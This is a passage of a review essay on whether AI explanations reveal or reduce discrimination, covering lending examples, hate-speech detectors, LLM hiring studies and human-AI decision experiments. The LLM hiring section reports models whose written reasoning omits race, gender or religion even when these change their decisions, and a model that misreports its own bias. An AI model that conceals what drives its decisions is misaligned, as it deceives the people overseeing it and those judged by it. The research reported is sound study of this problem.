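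PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the harder versions of this task. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, two simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model at all did as well or better. They can score well because the benchmark scores methods on finding the shapes, and a map of the shapes need not explain how a particular classifier works. The filters failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no sharp edges.

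Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which a hospital with real scans couldn't do. PatternLocal needs training data similar to the case being explained, and it works best when images line up with one another, as medical scans usually do. Its creators regard its maps as suggestive rather than definitive.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they design a method. They propose six steps:

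1. Ask the people concerned what they need to know.
2. Turn that into a formal problem with stated requirements.
3. Design a method to solve it.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as its stability.

A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer which inputs the software doesn't need. Haufe and colleagues think no single explanation can answer all three questions.

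Defining the problem can also show that it can't be solved with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who defined recourse as the smallest set of real changes that would lead to a different decision, and proved that finding it generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another. Lenders rarely have this knowledge, and Karimi and colleagues also developed methods that need only part of it. The proposed process is limited at its second step, because a proof can show that a method meets a formal requirement but not that the requirement captures what the regulator or the doctor wanted to know.

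## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

A regulator who wants to know whether a model discriminates first has to decide what would count as discrimination, and much of the research on explanations leaves this open. In September 2022 Deck and colleagues searched for papers that connect explanations of AI with fairness. From 1,003 records they kept 122 that made explicit claims about the connection, and by following citations they reached 175. They sorted the claims into seven types and raised objections to each:

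| Claim | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Explanations help achieve fairness (of no particular kind) | Ideas of fairness conflict, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A model's reliance on a protected attribute doesn't determine whether groups get equal results |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The analysis assumes a definition of unfairness, and often a causal theory that may be wrong |
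| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing a protected attribute's influence can harm the group it was meant to protect |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | The people who produce an explanation may have an interest in what it shows |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair |
| They help people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations don't give people the information they would need |

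The claims about reporting, tracing and reducing unfairness depend on what an explanation can reveal about the model. Researchers who make these claims often look at the importance score of a protected attribute such as race. A low score does not guarantee demographic parity, though some have treated it as a guarantee. An example with two simple lenders shows why it is not.

### Importance scores and approval rates

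Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Its model approves applicants who live in the northern district of a city and rejects the rest. Eighty applicants from group A live there, but only 20 from group B do. The model does not use group membership, so any method that describes only the model's calculation gives membership a score of zero. Yet the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

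The version of SHAP that infers unknown features from known ones does attribute some of the approval to group membership. Suppose the chance of approval is 50% for applicants in general, 80% for someone known to be in group A, and 100% for someone known to live in the district. For an approved applicant from group A, averaging over the two orders in which these features can be added, membership contributes ½ × (80 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 15 percentage points, and the district contributes the other 35. This exposes the proxy, but an auditor needs to know people's groups to calculate it, and could then simply compare the groups' approval rates.

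Suppose another lender uses credit scores, and a single cut-off of 600 would approve 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. The lender instead sets the cut-off at 600 for group A and 550 for group B, which approves 50% of each. Group membership now decides the outcome for everyone who scores between 550 and 600, so group membership gets a substantial importance score. For someone in group A who scored 570, a true counterfactual explanation would be "We would have approved you if you had belonged to group B".

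The first lender violates demographic parity with a score of zero, and the second satisfies it with a high score. Deck and colleagues give two general reasons why this can happen: proxies can stand in for the protected attribute, and groups can differ in how often they meet a criterion, in which case a lender may need to use the attribute to get equal results.

Early explanation software gave auditors little help with any of this. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) applied four explanation tools to models trained on the COMPAS data. All four could identify the most influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of a protected attribute, and only one included a measure of the model's overall fairness. The researchers recorded only whether each feature existed, without testing how well it worked.

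### Equal treatment and equal results

The lender with two cut-offs treats two people with the same credit score differently, so people who think fairness means equal treatment will object to it. Those who think fairness means equal results will object to the lender that approves applicants from one district. An importance score is evidence about treatment, so an auditor who wants to know about results has to count approvals and refusals in each group.

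The simplest form of equal treatment is to ignore the protected attribute, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Reuben Binns argues that this makes sense only if differences between groups come from people's own choices and not from injustice. Deck and colleagues give college admission tests as an example. Students with more money can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that knows the group may therefore judge applicants more fairly.

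The same could be true of the credit scores. If people in group B with a score of 550 repay as often as people in group A with 600, perhaps because they have had less chance to build up a credit history, the two cut-offs correct a flaw in the score. If they repay less often, the lender accepts extra losses to equalize approval rates. The importance of group membership is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires repayment records.

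This is also why trying to repair a model by suppressing a protected attribute can do harm. Hateful language, for example, differs depending on the group it targets, so a detector that ignores these differences may learn the patterns that suit the majority and miss abuse of other groups.

Those who care about equal treatment can reply that equal results may hide unequal treatment, as with the lender whose penalty for career breaks was offset by an advantage for women elsewhere. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) presents a training method for medical image classifiers that penalises differences between groups in each feature's contribution, as well as gaps in the output. It also measures how much the differences in contribution cancel out, but only as a warning sign, because a model with little cancellation can still have large gaps.

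Ferrara describes a way to look for unequal treatment without deciding in advance which features matter. An auditor collects explanations for many people and trains a second classifier to guess each person's group from the explanation alone. If the guesses are much better than chance, the reasons for the model's decisions may differ between groups. This test would catch the one-district lender, even though the explanations give group membership a score of zero. A classifier that guessed "A" whenever the district counted in an applicant's favour, and "B" otherwise, would be right for 160 of the 200 applicants.

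But the test would also flag a lender that relied on income, if incomes differed between the groups. It can't distinguish a proxy from a legitimate reason that is more common in one group, so someone still has to decide whether income or district is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan.

### Tracing influence through proxies

Causal methods try to give this decision a firmer basis. The researcher draws a diagram showing which variables affect which others. For the one-district lender, one arrow might run from group to district and another from district to approval. No arrow runs directly from group to approval, so the direct effect of membership is zero, and the whole gap of 60 percentage points is an indirect effect through the district. Some methods then remove a protected attribute's influence from the model's output while trying to preserve the influence of everything else.

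The result depends on whether the diagram is correct. Suppose the two groups are religions. If landlords in the northern district turn away people from group B, religion affects where people live, and the gap is an effect of religion. Alternatively, many families in that district may have come from a country where most people belong to group A. Religion and district would then have a common cause, and religion might have no effect on where anyone lives. The 200 applications would look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs outside knowledge of the city to choose between the diagrams.

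Deck and colleagues also report a deeper objection by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. A causal diagram treats a person's occupation or career breaks as separate effects of sex, but some of those supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. If so, it may not make sense to ask what the model would have decided about the same woman if she had been a man and nothing else had changed.

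Correlated features cause another problem, because which of them a model relies on can depend on luck. If race and postcode carry nearly the same information, one round of training may produce a model that relies mostly on race, and the next a model that relies mostly on postcode, with equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave computer-checked proofs that no ranking of correlated features can at once be true to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. This is because, if two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders of importance, a ranking that is true to one model must be false to the other.

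Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68%. When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time, and the researchers conclude that using SHAP to check for discrimination by proxy amounts to tossing a coin. That conclusion is too strong for an auditor examining the one model a lender uses, since the researchers accept that SHAP calculates its scores correctly for each model. Their result matters more if the lender retrains the model every month, or if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the lender's data. The researchers recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models, which makes reversals rare but leaves interchangeable features tied. For race and postcode, a tie may be the right answer, because the data don't favour either.

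All this assumes that whoever supplies the explanation is trying to be accurate. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a supplier can make explanations look innocent to conceal discrimination.

### Explanations of hate speech detectors

Researchers have tested several of these uses together on software that flags toxic online comments. They ran five language models (the older classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, and three small chat models) on two large collections of comments that mention race, gender or religion. To measure how unfair a prediction was, they swapped the group mentioned in the comment, such as by changing "women" to "men", and recorded how much the model's output changed. They then checked whether explanations gave more importance to words naming a group when the prediction was more unfair.

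Importance scores from some explanation methods correlated with a model's unfairness. One such method, occlusion, deletes a word and records how the output changes. For comments about race, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with unfairness in BERT, or 0.66 ignoring the direction of the change. The correlation was only 0.21 for a version of SHAP and 0.06 for one gradient method. The results were weaker for the chat model Qwen3-4B, where the best methods reached 0.32. Part of occlusion's success is unsurprising, because deleting the word "women" is a lot like changing it to "men".

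The methods that scored best on standard tests of faithfulness were not necessarily the best at finding bias. The most faithful method for BERT had a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness. In a small trial, six people saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how biased the predictions seemed. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 for the best method and −0.08 for the worst.

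Asking the model about its own bias worked much worse. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by bias, and these were on average less unfair than the rest. The researchers instead used a gradient method to find the half of the predictions that relied most on group words. Average unfairness on a 100-point scale was 5.02 in that half and 0.09 in the other.

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers compared each original model with versions they had tried to make less biased. The obvious alternative to explanations, running the swap test on a few hundred extra comments, ranked the chat models' versions perfectly by how unfair they later proved to be. No explanation method consistently matched it. The researchers suspect that reducing bias also changes how a model spreads importance over words, so the same score no longer means the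 same thing in different models.

The swap test measures equal treatment. The researchers also tried to predict which versions would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, a measure closer to equal results. Predictions based on explanations were no better than chance, though neither were predictions based on measuring the gaps directly on the extra comments.

Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words, so that training minimised

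(error on the task) + α × (importance of group words)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced several kinds of unfairness at little cost in accuracy. With one method, the racial gap in how often BERT missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers tuned the penalty with that gap in mind.

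A simpler remedy is to train the model on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped, which requires no explanations. In a preliminary experiment on race, this reduced average unfairness to about 0.55, compared with 1.47 for one of the explanation penalties. Combining the two reduced it almost to zero.

Training a model to have innocent-looking explanations might merely hide its bias, so the researchers checked whether explanations could still reveal any bias that remained. Occlusion still revealed it, but explanations based on attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words, became much less useful, especially when the penalty was also based on attention.

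The experiment covers only bias tied to words on a list. Shortening the list to a few pronouns made little difference for gender. But a detector can also be biased against comments written in African-American English, where no single word identifies the group.

### Hiring decisions by language models

Language models can give reasons for a decision in words, and a reader can check those reasons for signs of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to invite the person to an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

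With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The differences persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from the description of one company, Meta.

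The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at the 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning in those cases did not mention race or gender either.

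In one example, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations cited the candidate's long experience, military background and unpolished formatting, but the strengths outweighed the concerns only in the explanation for Williams. A reviewer who read just one of the explanations would probably find it reasonable, and would have to compare the two to see that something is wrong.

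Models don't always leave such factors out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for hidden influences on decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions. The method uses a language model to suggest factors that might matter, edits applications to add or remove each factor, and checks whether the decisions change and whether the reasoning given for them cites the factor.

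Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision changed. In hiring, six of the seven models tested cited the ability to speak Spanish too often for it to count as hidden. The seventh, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points and mostly left this out. A model's reasoning is therefore useful evidence of discrimination if it cites religion as grounds for refusing a loan, but the lack of any mention of religion is no evidence that the model didn't discriminate. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair, and favouring Spanish speakers may be fair when the job requires Spanish.

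Karvonen and Marks had more success using the models' internal representations. They ran four open models on invented scenarios that differed only in a person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to race or gender. While the model processed a résumé, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along each direction to make it harder for the model to distinguish the groups.

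This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, although the directions came from scenarios that didn't use colleges. Deleting only the names from résumés would have left that clue in place.

The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. One model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic setting after the edit, up from 53.5%. Closing even a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would increase the average by only about 6 points, so the edit probably changed more than the bias.

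The researchers found the bias by comparing decisions on paired résumés and used the models' internals to reduce it. They also explored whether the internals could reveal bias beforehand. The more a model's race- or gender-related features influenced its answers in simple tests, the more biased it seemed to become in realistic ones. Some of these features were active even when the written reasoning didn't mention race or gender. But the researchers had few models to compare and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

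### A test with known answers

To settle whether explanations can reveal discrimination, researchers would need models in which they had planted it. Some models would use group membership directly, and others would use only a proxy. Some would treat the groups differently but approve them at equal rates, and some would be fair by every standard in the experiment. The researchers would tell the auditors which standard to apply, because the lender with two cut-offs discriminates by one standard but not by another.

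All the auditors would get the decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and could run the model on altered applications. A random half would also get explanations. The researchers would count false accusations as well as violations found, because an auditor who flags every model would find every violation. Explanations probably wouldn't help auditors find unequal approval rates, which they can calculate from the decisions and groups. Explanations would be useful if auditors who had them found more cases of unequal treatment that nobody had thought to test for, in the same amount of time.

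The researchers should then repeat the trial without telling anyone which group each applicant belongs to, since many lenders don't have that information. Auditors could no longer compare approval rates between groups, so explanations would be most useful here. But the explanations might also fail, because an auditor who sees that a model relies on the northern district still has to find out who lives there.

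## Do people who see explanations decide more fairly?

An auditor can examine a whole model, but a loan officer, manager or doctor usually sees its advice about one person at a time and has to decide whether to follow it. Supporters hope that explanations will help these people recognise unfair advice and overrule it. Some experiments measure how fair people's decisions are, and others measure only how fair the system seems to them. The results can differ because someone can call a model unfair and still follow its advice.

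### Noticing bias without correcting it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction to help them. The applications came from a real lending website, but the researchers added one invented detail to each. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, which could act as a proxy for gender because it was sometimes a women's college. In the model's training data, 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time.

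Participants first judged five men and five women. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so women's acceptance rate was 67% of men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how strongly each feature pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment.

When the chart included gender, people were more likely to notice that the model was unfair than when they had no chart. But they accepted fewer women and about as many men, so their decisions became less equal. When the chart included a university, people were no more likely to notice the unfairness, and they again accepted fewer women.

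Participants' comments suggest that they treated the model's weights as facts about the applicants. One participant who saw a chart wrote of someone from a women's college that "the applicant didn't go to a good college". People without a chart relied on their own opinions of the universities, and one had never heard of Kenyon College.

The task may partly explain why people noticed the bias and still followed it. They had to predict repayment, not choose who deserved a loan, and women repaid late more often in the invented data. Someone could think it wrong to refuse a loan because of gender and still use gender to make a prediction. People who had to approve or refuse the loans might have acted differently. The charts also made people's predictions more accurate, but the researchers estimated accuracy from the same skewed data.

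After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also showed some of those who saw universities which ones were associated with women. Then everyone judged ten more applicants. People without charts did not decide significantly more equally than before. Among those with charts, the result depended on the invented detail:

- People who saw universities accepted more women, and the ratio between women's and men's acceptance rates improved. Their accuracy fell by about one percentage point if they also knew which universities were associated with women.
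- People who saw gender also accepted more women, but the ratio did not improve significantly.

The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. People who had both a chart and the disclosure decided no more fairly than people who had neither. How much of the change came from the disclosure is also hard to tell, because everyone received it and everyone answered questions about the model's fairness just beforehand. In every condition, people decided more equally than the model did alone.

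Overruling a model more often does not necessarily make decisions fairer either. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected attributes made the system seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overruled it more often, even when this made the combined decisions less fair.

### Over-reliance on advice

Over-reliance means following advice even when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person judged every photograph both with and without a model's help. The model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

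Some people saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the model's help:

| What people saw | Overall | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
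| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People with written explanations did best overall because the model was usually right, but their performance also dropped the most when it was wrong. The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but they often cited signs of cancer that were only partly present or hard to see. People without medical training could not easily tell these from clear signs.

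Xu and colleagues had trained this model to be about equally accurate for light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in people's accuracy between the two skin tones shrank from about three percentage points to 1.7. This supports using a balanced model, but it isn't evidence for explanations, since everyone had help from the same model.

With an unbalanced model, the same over-reliance could make decisions less fair. Suppose a model is right about 90% of light-skinned patients and 60% of dark-skinned patients, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment. For those who see only the prediction, the changes in accuracy would be:

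- Light skin: 0.9 × 8.6 − 0.1 × 14.6 = +6.3
- Dark skin: 0.6 × 8.6 − 0.4 × 14.6 = −0.7

The gap between the groups would widen by about 7 points. With written explanations, the same calculation gives +10.0 and −0.4, so the gap would widen by about 10 points. The more people rely on a model, the more of its inequality ends up in their decisions. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this pattern. Physicians' accuracy became more equal across skin tones with help from a model that was right 84% of the time, and less equal with one that was right 47%.

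Expertise may protect people from over-relying on a model. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the diseases in photographs. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The model's mistakes barely affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' training, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence that expertise helps is that 320 medical students deferred to the model more than the physicians did on the same task.

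The physicians gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from written explanations (about 18), though this difference could be due to chance. They were also more likely to defer to the model when they saw its advice and a written explanation before giving their own diagnosis. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggested remedy of having users give a diagnosis before they see the model's. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's weights did no harm when people wrote down their own estimates first. But Xu and colleagues found that the order made no difference to people's final accuracy.

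Research on accuracy more generally gives little reason to expect large benefits from explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, people given a model's advice with an explanation did only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. Haag found no significant difference between the effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

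Some explanation tools can be useful even if the average gain in accuracy is small. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 82.7% accurate with explanations and 79.9% accurate with predictions alone. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20. But these figures don't measure fairness, and in the loan experiment people's decisions became more accurate and less equal.

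### After the advice stops

Biased advice may also affect decisions people later make on their own. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to play a hiring manager and choose between two candidates 60 times. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with advice from a supposed AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. Each candidate had a portrait and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man competed with a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

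Half the participants also received a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." These explanations were plausible but false, because in these pairs the recommendation depended only on gender. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to faithful explanations.

The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the assistant. They followed it about 70% of the time when the candidates had similar scores. Of the 294 participants who passed the quality checks, only eight noticed any systematic bias.

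The explanations did seem to affect the final 20 choices. People who had received biased advice without explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant favoured, while those who had also received explanations shifted towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people react against the assistant, perhaps because they sensed the bias but could not name it.

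This reversal needs replication. To separate bias from merit, Kuhl and Bush counted only choices between candidates with equal total scores. These ties were rare, so only 130 participants saw one both before and after the advice, and many of their results probably rest on one or two choices in each phase. The effect also conflicts with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, described by Goyal and colleagues, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions and they continued to do so after the predictions and explanations were gone.

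Even if the reversal is real, it does not make decisions fair, because a manager who starts favouring women after using a tool biased towards men has replaced one bias with another.

### Decisions that merely seem fair

Many studies ask people how fair a system seems without measuring their decisions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied six ways of displaying explanations, including LIME and SHAP charts, with 818 people who were not machine learning experts. The better people understood a biased model, the more biased they thought it was and the less they trusted it, as supporters of explanation would hope.

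Kaufman and colleagues found that making a model fairer increased trust, but so did changing the display so that the model seemed less biased, even though its bias stayed the same and people understood it almost as well. A company could therefore improve its fairness ratings by redesigning a chart, so ratings are useful for studying whether people accept a system but not for measuring how it treats them.

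Explanations can also mislead people comparing models. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained three face-recognition models on artificial faces. One was trained on a balanced set, and the other two on sets in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned people appeared only from the front. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons of saliency maps from pairs of models.

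The 40 participants chose the fair model over the one with only frontal dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. They chose the model with only frontal light-skinned faces over the fair one 58.1% of the time. If they had been guessing, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% would be 0.5%, but that calculation treats every choice as independent, although the same 40 people made them all. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that saliency maps reliably expose this kind of bias, and weaker evidence that they steer people towards the biased model.

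### People who avoid explanations

In most experiments, researchers show participants the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let many participants choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their answers could determine who received real loans of $10,000. An AI rated one borrower as low-risk and another as high-risk. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to recruit 2,500 participants and let them either follow the AI and approve one loan or overrule it and approve both.

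Chan's participants were more likely to overrule the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers for being female or non-white. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can change decisions in favour of people a model disadvantages. The loan-prediction experiment had a different result, perhaps because Chan's participants decided who got the money and could help the second borrower without taking a loan away from the first.

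But Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings and only about 45% chose to see explanations. Chan paid some participants a bonus that depended on repayment and paid others regardless of the outcome. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were keener to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation.

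Chan considers this wilful ignorance, since people could follow the profitable advice without learning that it was discriminatory. Two variations of the experiment support this reading. The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to be purely about finances.

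A second experiment suggests that people also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't at stake. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused an AI to rate a loan as high-risk. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the rating, they would know to discount the rating. Yet they offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose only when Chan took them through the reasoning, in which case they increased by 23.7%.

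A bank that adds an explanation button therefore can't assume that its loan officers will press it, particularly if their pay depends on repayment. Chan's design also gives reason for caution about other experiments, because people who decide more fairly after a researcher shows them an explanation may not do so in a job where they can ignore it.

### Parole decisions and the number of cases

Daish, Dix and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). In their experiment, 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers made four copies of each history, for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so every group had the same histories and rate of reoffending. Any consistent difference in how a participant treated the groups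 would then be bias.

Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The AI was not real. Its recommendations were right half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts, which therefore contained no information about the candidates or about whether to trust a particular recommendation.

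Daish and colleagues measured the absolute gap between the rates at which each participant denied parole to Black and white candidates. The gap averaged 27.1 percentage points without the AI, 18.8 with the AI, and 14.4 with the AI and the charts. They conclude that explanations of a model's fairness lead people to decide more fairly.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tosses a coin for each of eight candidates could easily deny parole to three of the four Black candidates and two of the four white ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Because the gap is recorded as a positive number whichever group does worse, averaging over many people doesn't cancel out these chance differences.

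Daish and colleagues do not report how large these accidental gaps should be, but the calculation is short. If an unbiased person judges *n* candidates of each race and denies parole to each with probability ½, the expected absolute gap is

$$\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}$$

With four candidates of each race, this is 70/256, or 27.3 percentage points. The results for all three conditions are:

| Condition | Decisions | Candidates of each race | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
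|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 4 | 27.3 | 27.1 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 8 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 16 | 14.0 | 14.4 |

An unbiased person who decided at random would therefore have seemed to become fairer by almost exactly the reported amount. The same formula fits another of the study's measures, the racial gap in how often people released candidates who went on to reoffend. Chance alone would give gaps of 37.5, 27.3 and 19.6 points, and the reported gaps are 34.4, 26.0 and 19.8.

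The gap in denials between men and women also shrank, from 22.9 to 18.8 to 11.7 points, although the charts concerned only race. The growing number of decisions would explain this, though Daish and colleagues find it puzzling.

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment ruled out this problem, because the variability from the different numbers of decisions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the table. The match doesn't prove that the charts had no effect, since real participants did not toss coins, but it means that the reported gaps are not evidence of an effect. The researchers could check their existing data by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions at random from each condition and comparing the sets.

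The other results suggest at most a small effect. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions, and the charts did not significantly change how often they followed the AI. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts.

### A trial of decisions

A more conclusive trial would recruit people who make such decisions for a living and give them their usual incentives. Half would receive a model's advice alone, and the other half the same advice with explanations. Everyone would judge the same number of applicants. As in the proposed trial of auditors, the researchers would build discrimination into some models and leave others fair.

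Each participant would judge pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's group, spaced far enough apart that nobody noticed the pairing. The researchers would subtract one group's approval rate from the other's and keep the sign, so that accidental gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. They would also test for equal opportunity, using past applicants whose repayment they knew.

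The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose each person judges ten applicants from each group and approves about half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the average gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 315 people who see explanations and as many who don't.

Explanations would pass the test if they reduced the gap when the model was biased and didn't create one when it was fair. The researchers would ask participants how fair the system seemed only after the last decision, since asking earlier might change how they decide. They should also let another group choose whether to open the explanations, because a benefit that depends on requiring people to read them would be lost in the many offices that don't.

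Another group should receive advice from a corrected model without explanations. If that group made the fairest decisions, a lender would do better to repair the model than to rely on staff to notice and correct the bias in each case.

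## Do explanations protect the people affected by decisions?

Knowing why a lender refused them may help people contest the refusal or find recourse, as Wachter and colleagues intend, even though they can't fix the lender's model or control how carefully staff read its output. For instance, someone who learns that a low income led to the refusal may realise that the lender has the wrong figure. Without the reason, they might have to check tens of thousands of records to find the mistake.

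### The case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to pursue those interests under the rules. People need to have some say in the rules, to plan their lives to meet them, and to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair.

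Vredenburgh's argument concerns public and private institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. A few people in them have power over everyone else's prospects, and outsiders often don't know the rules. She holds that this power is fair and legitimate only if the people subject to it can advocate for themselves, which requires knowing the rules and the reasons for them. She concludes that people have a right to explanations if the drawbacks of providing them are tolerable.

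Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfair treatment may not be enough for people to see what is wrong with a decision. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on this evidence. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see what was wrong with using it. This is plausible, but the case also suggests that a lawyer can be more useful than an explanation, since Behm's father was able to file the complaint without an explanation.

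Cost is a harder problem, because a short explanation may leave out what matters, few people can use a long one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud shows how this could work. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest appeared to earn 500 a fortnight throughout. As a result, seasonal workers who had honestly claimed benefits while out of work received debt notices. Anyone who knew the general method could see the mistake without a personal explanation.

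To explain opaque models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques such as building a simpler model that imitates the original, and describes the resulting explanations as possible and cheap. They are cheap, but Rudin's objection applies: the simpler model does not always accurately represent what the original does. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who receive them.

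Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation. According to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary of their article by the research group MINT, they argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes matter.

### What the law requires

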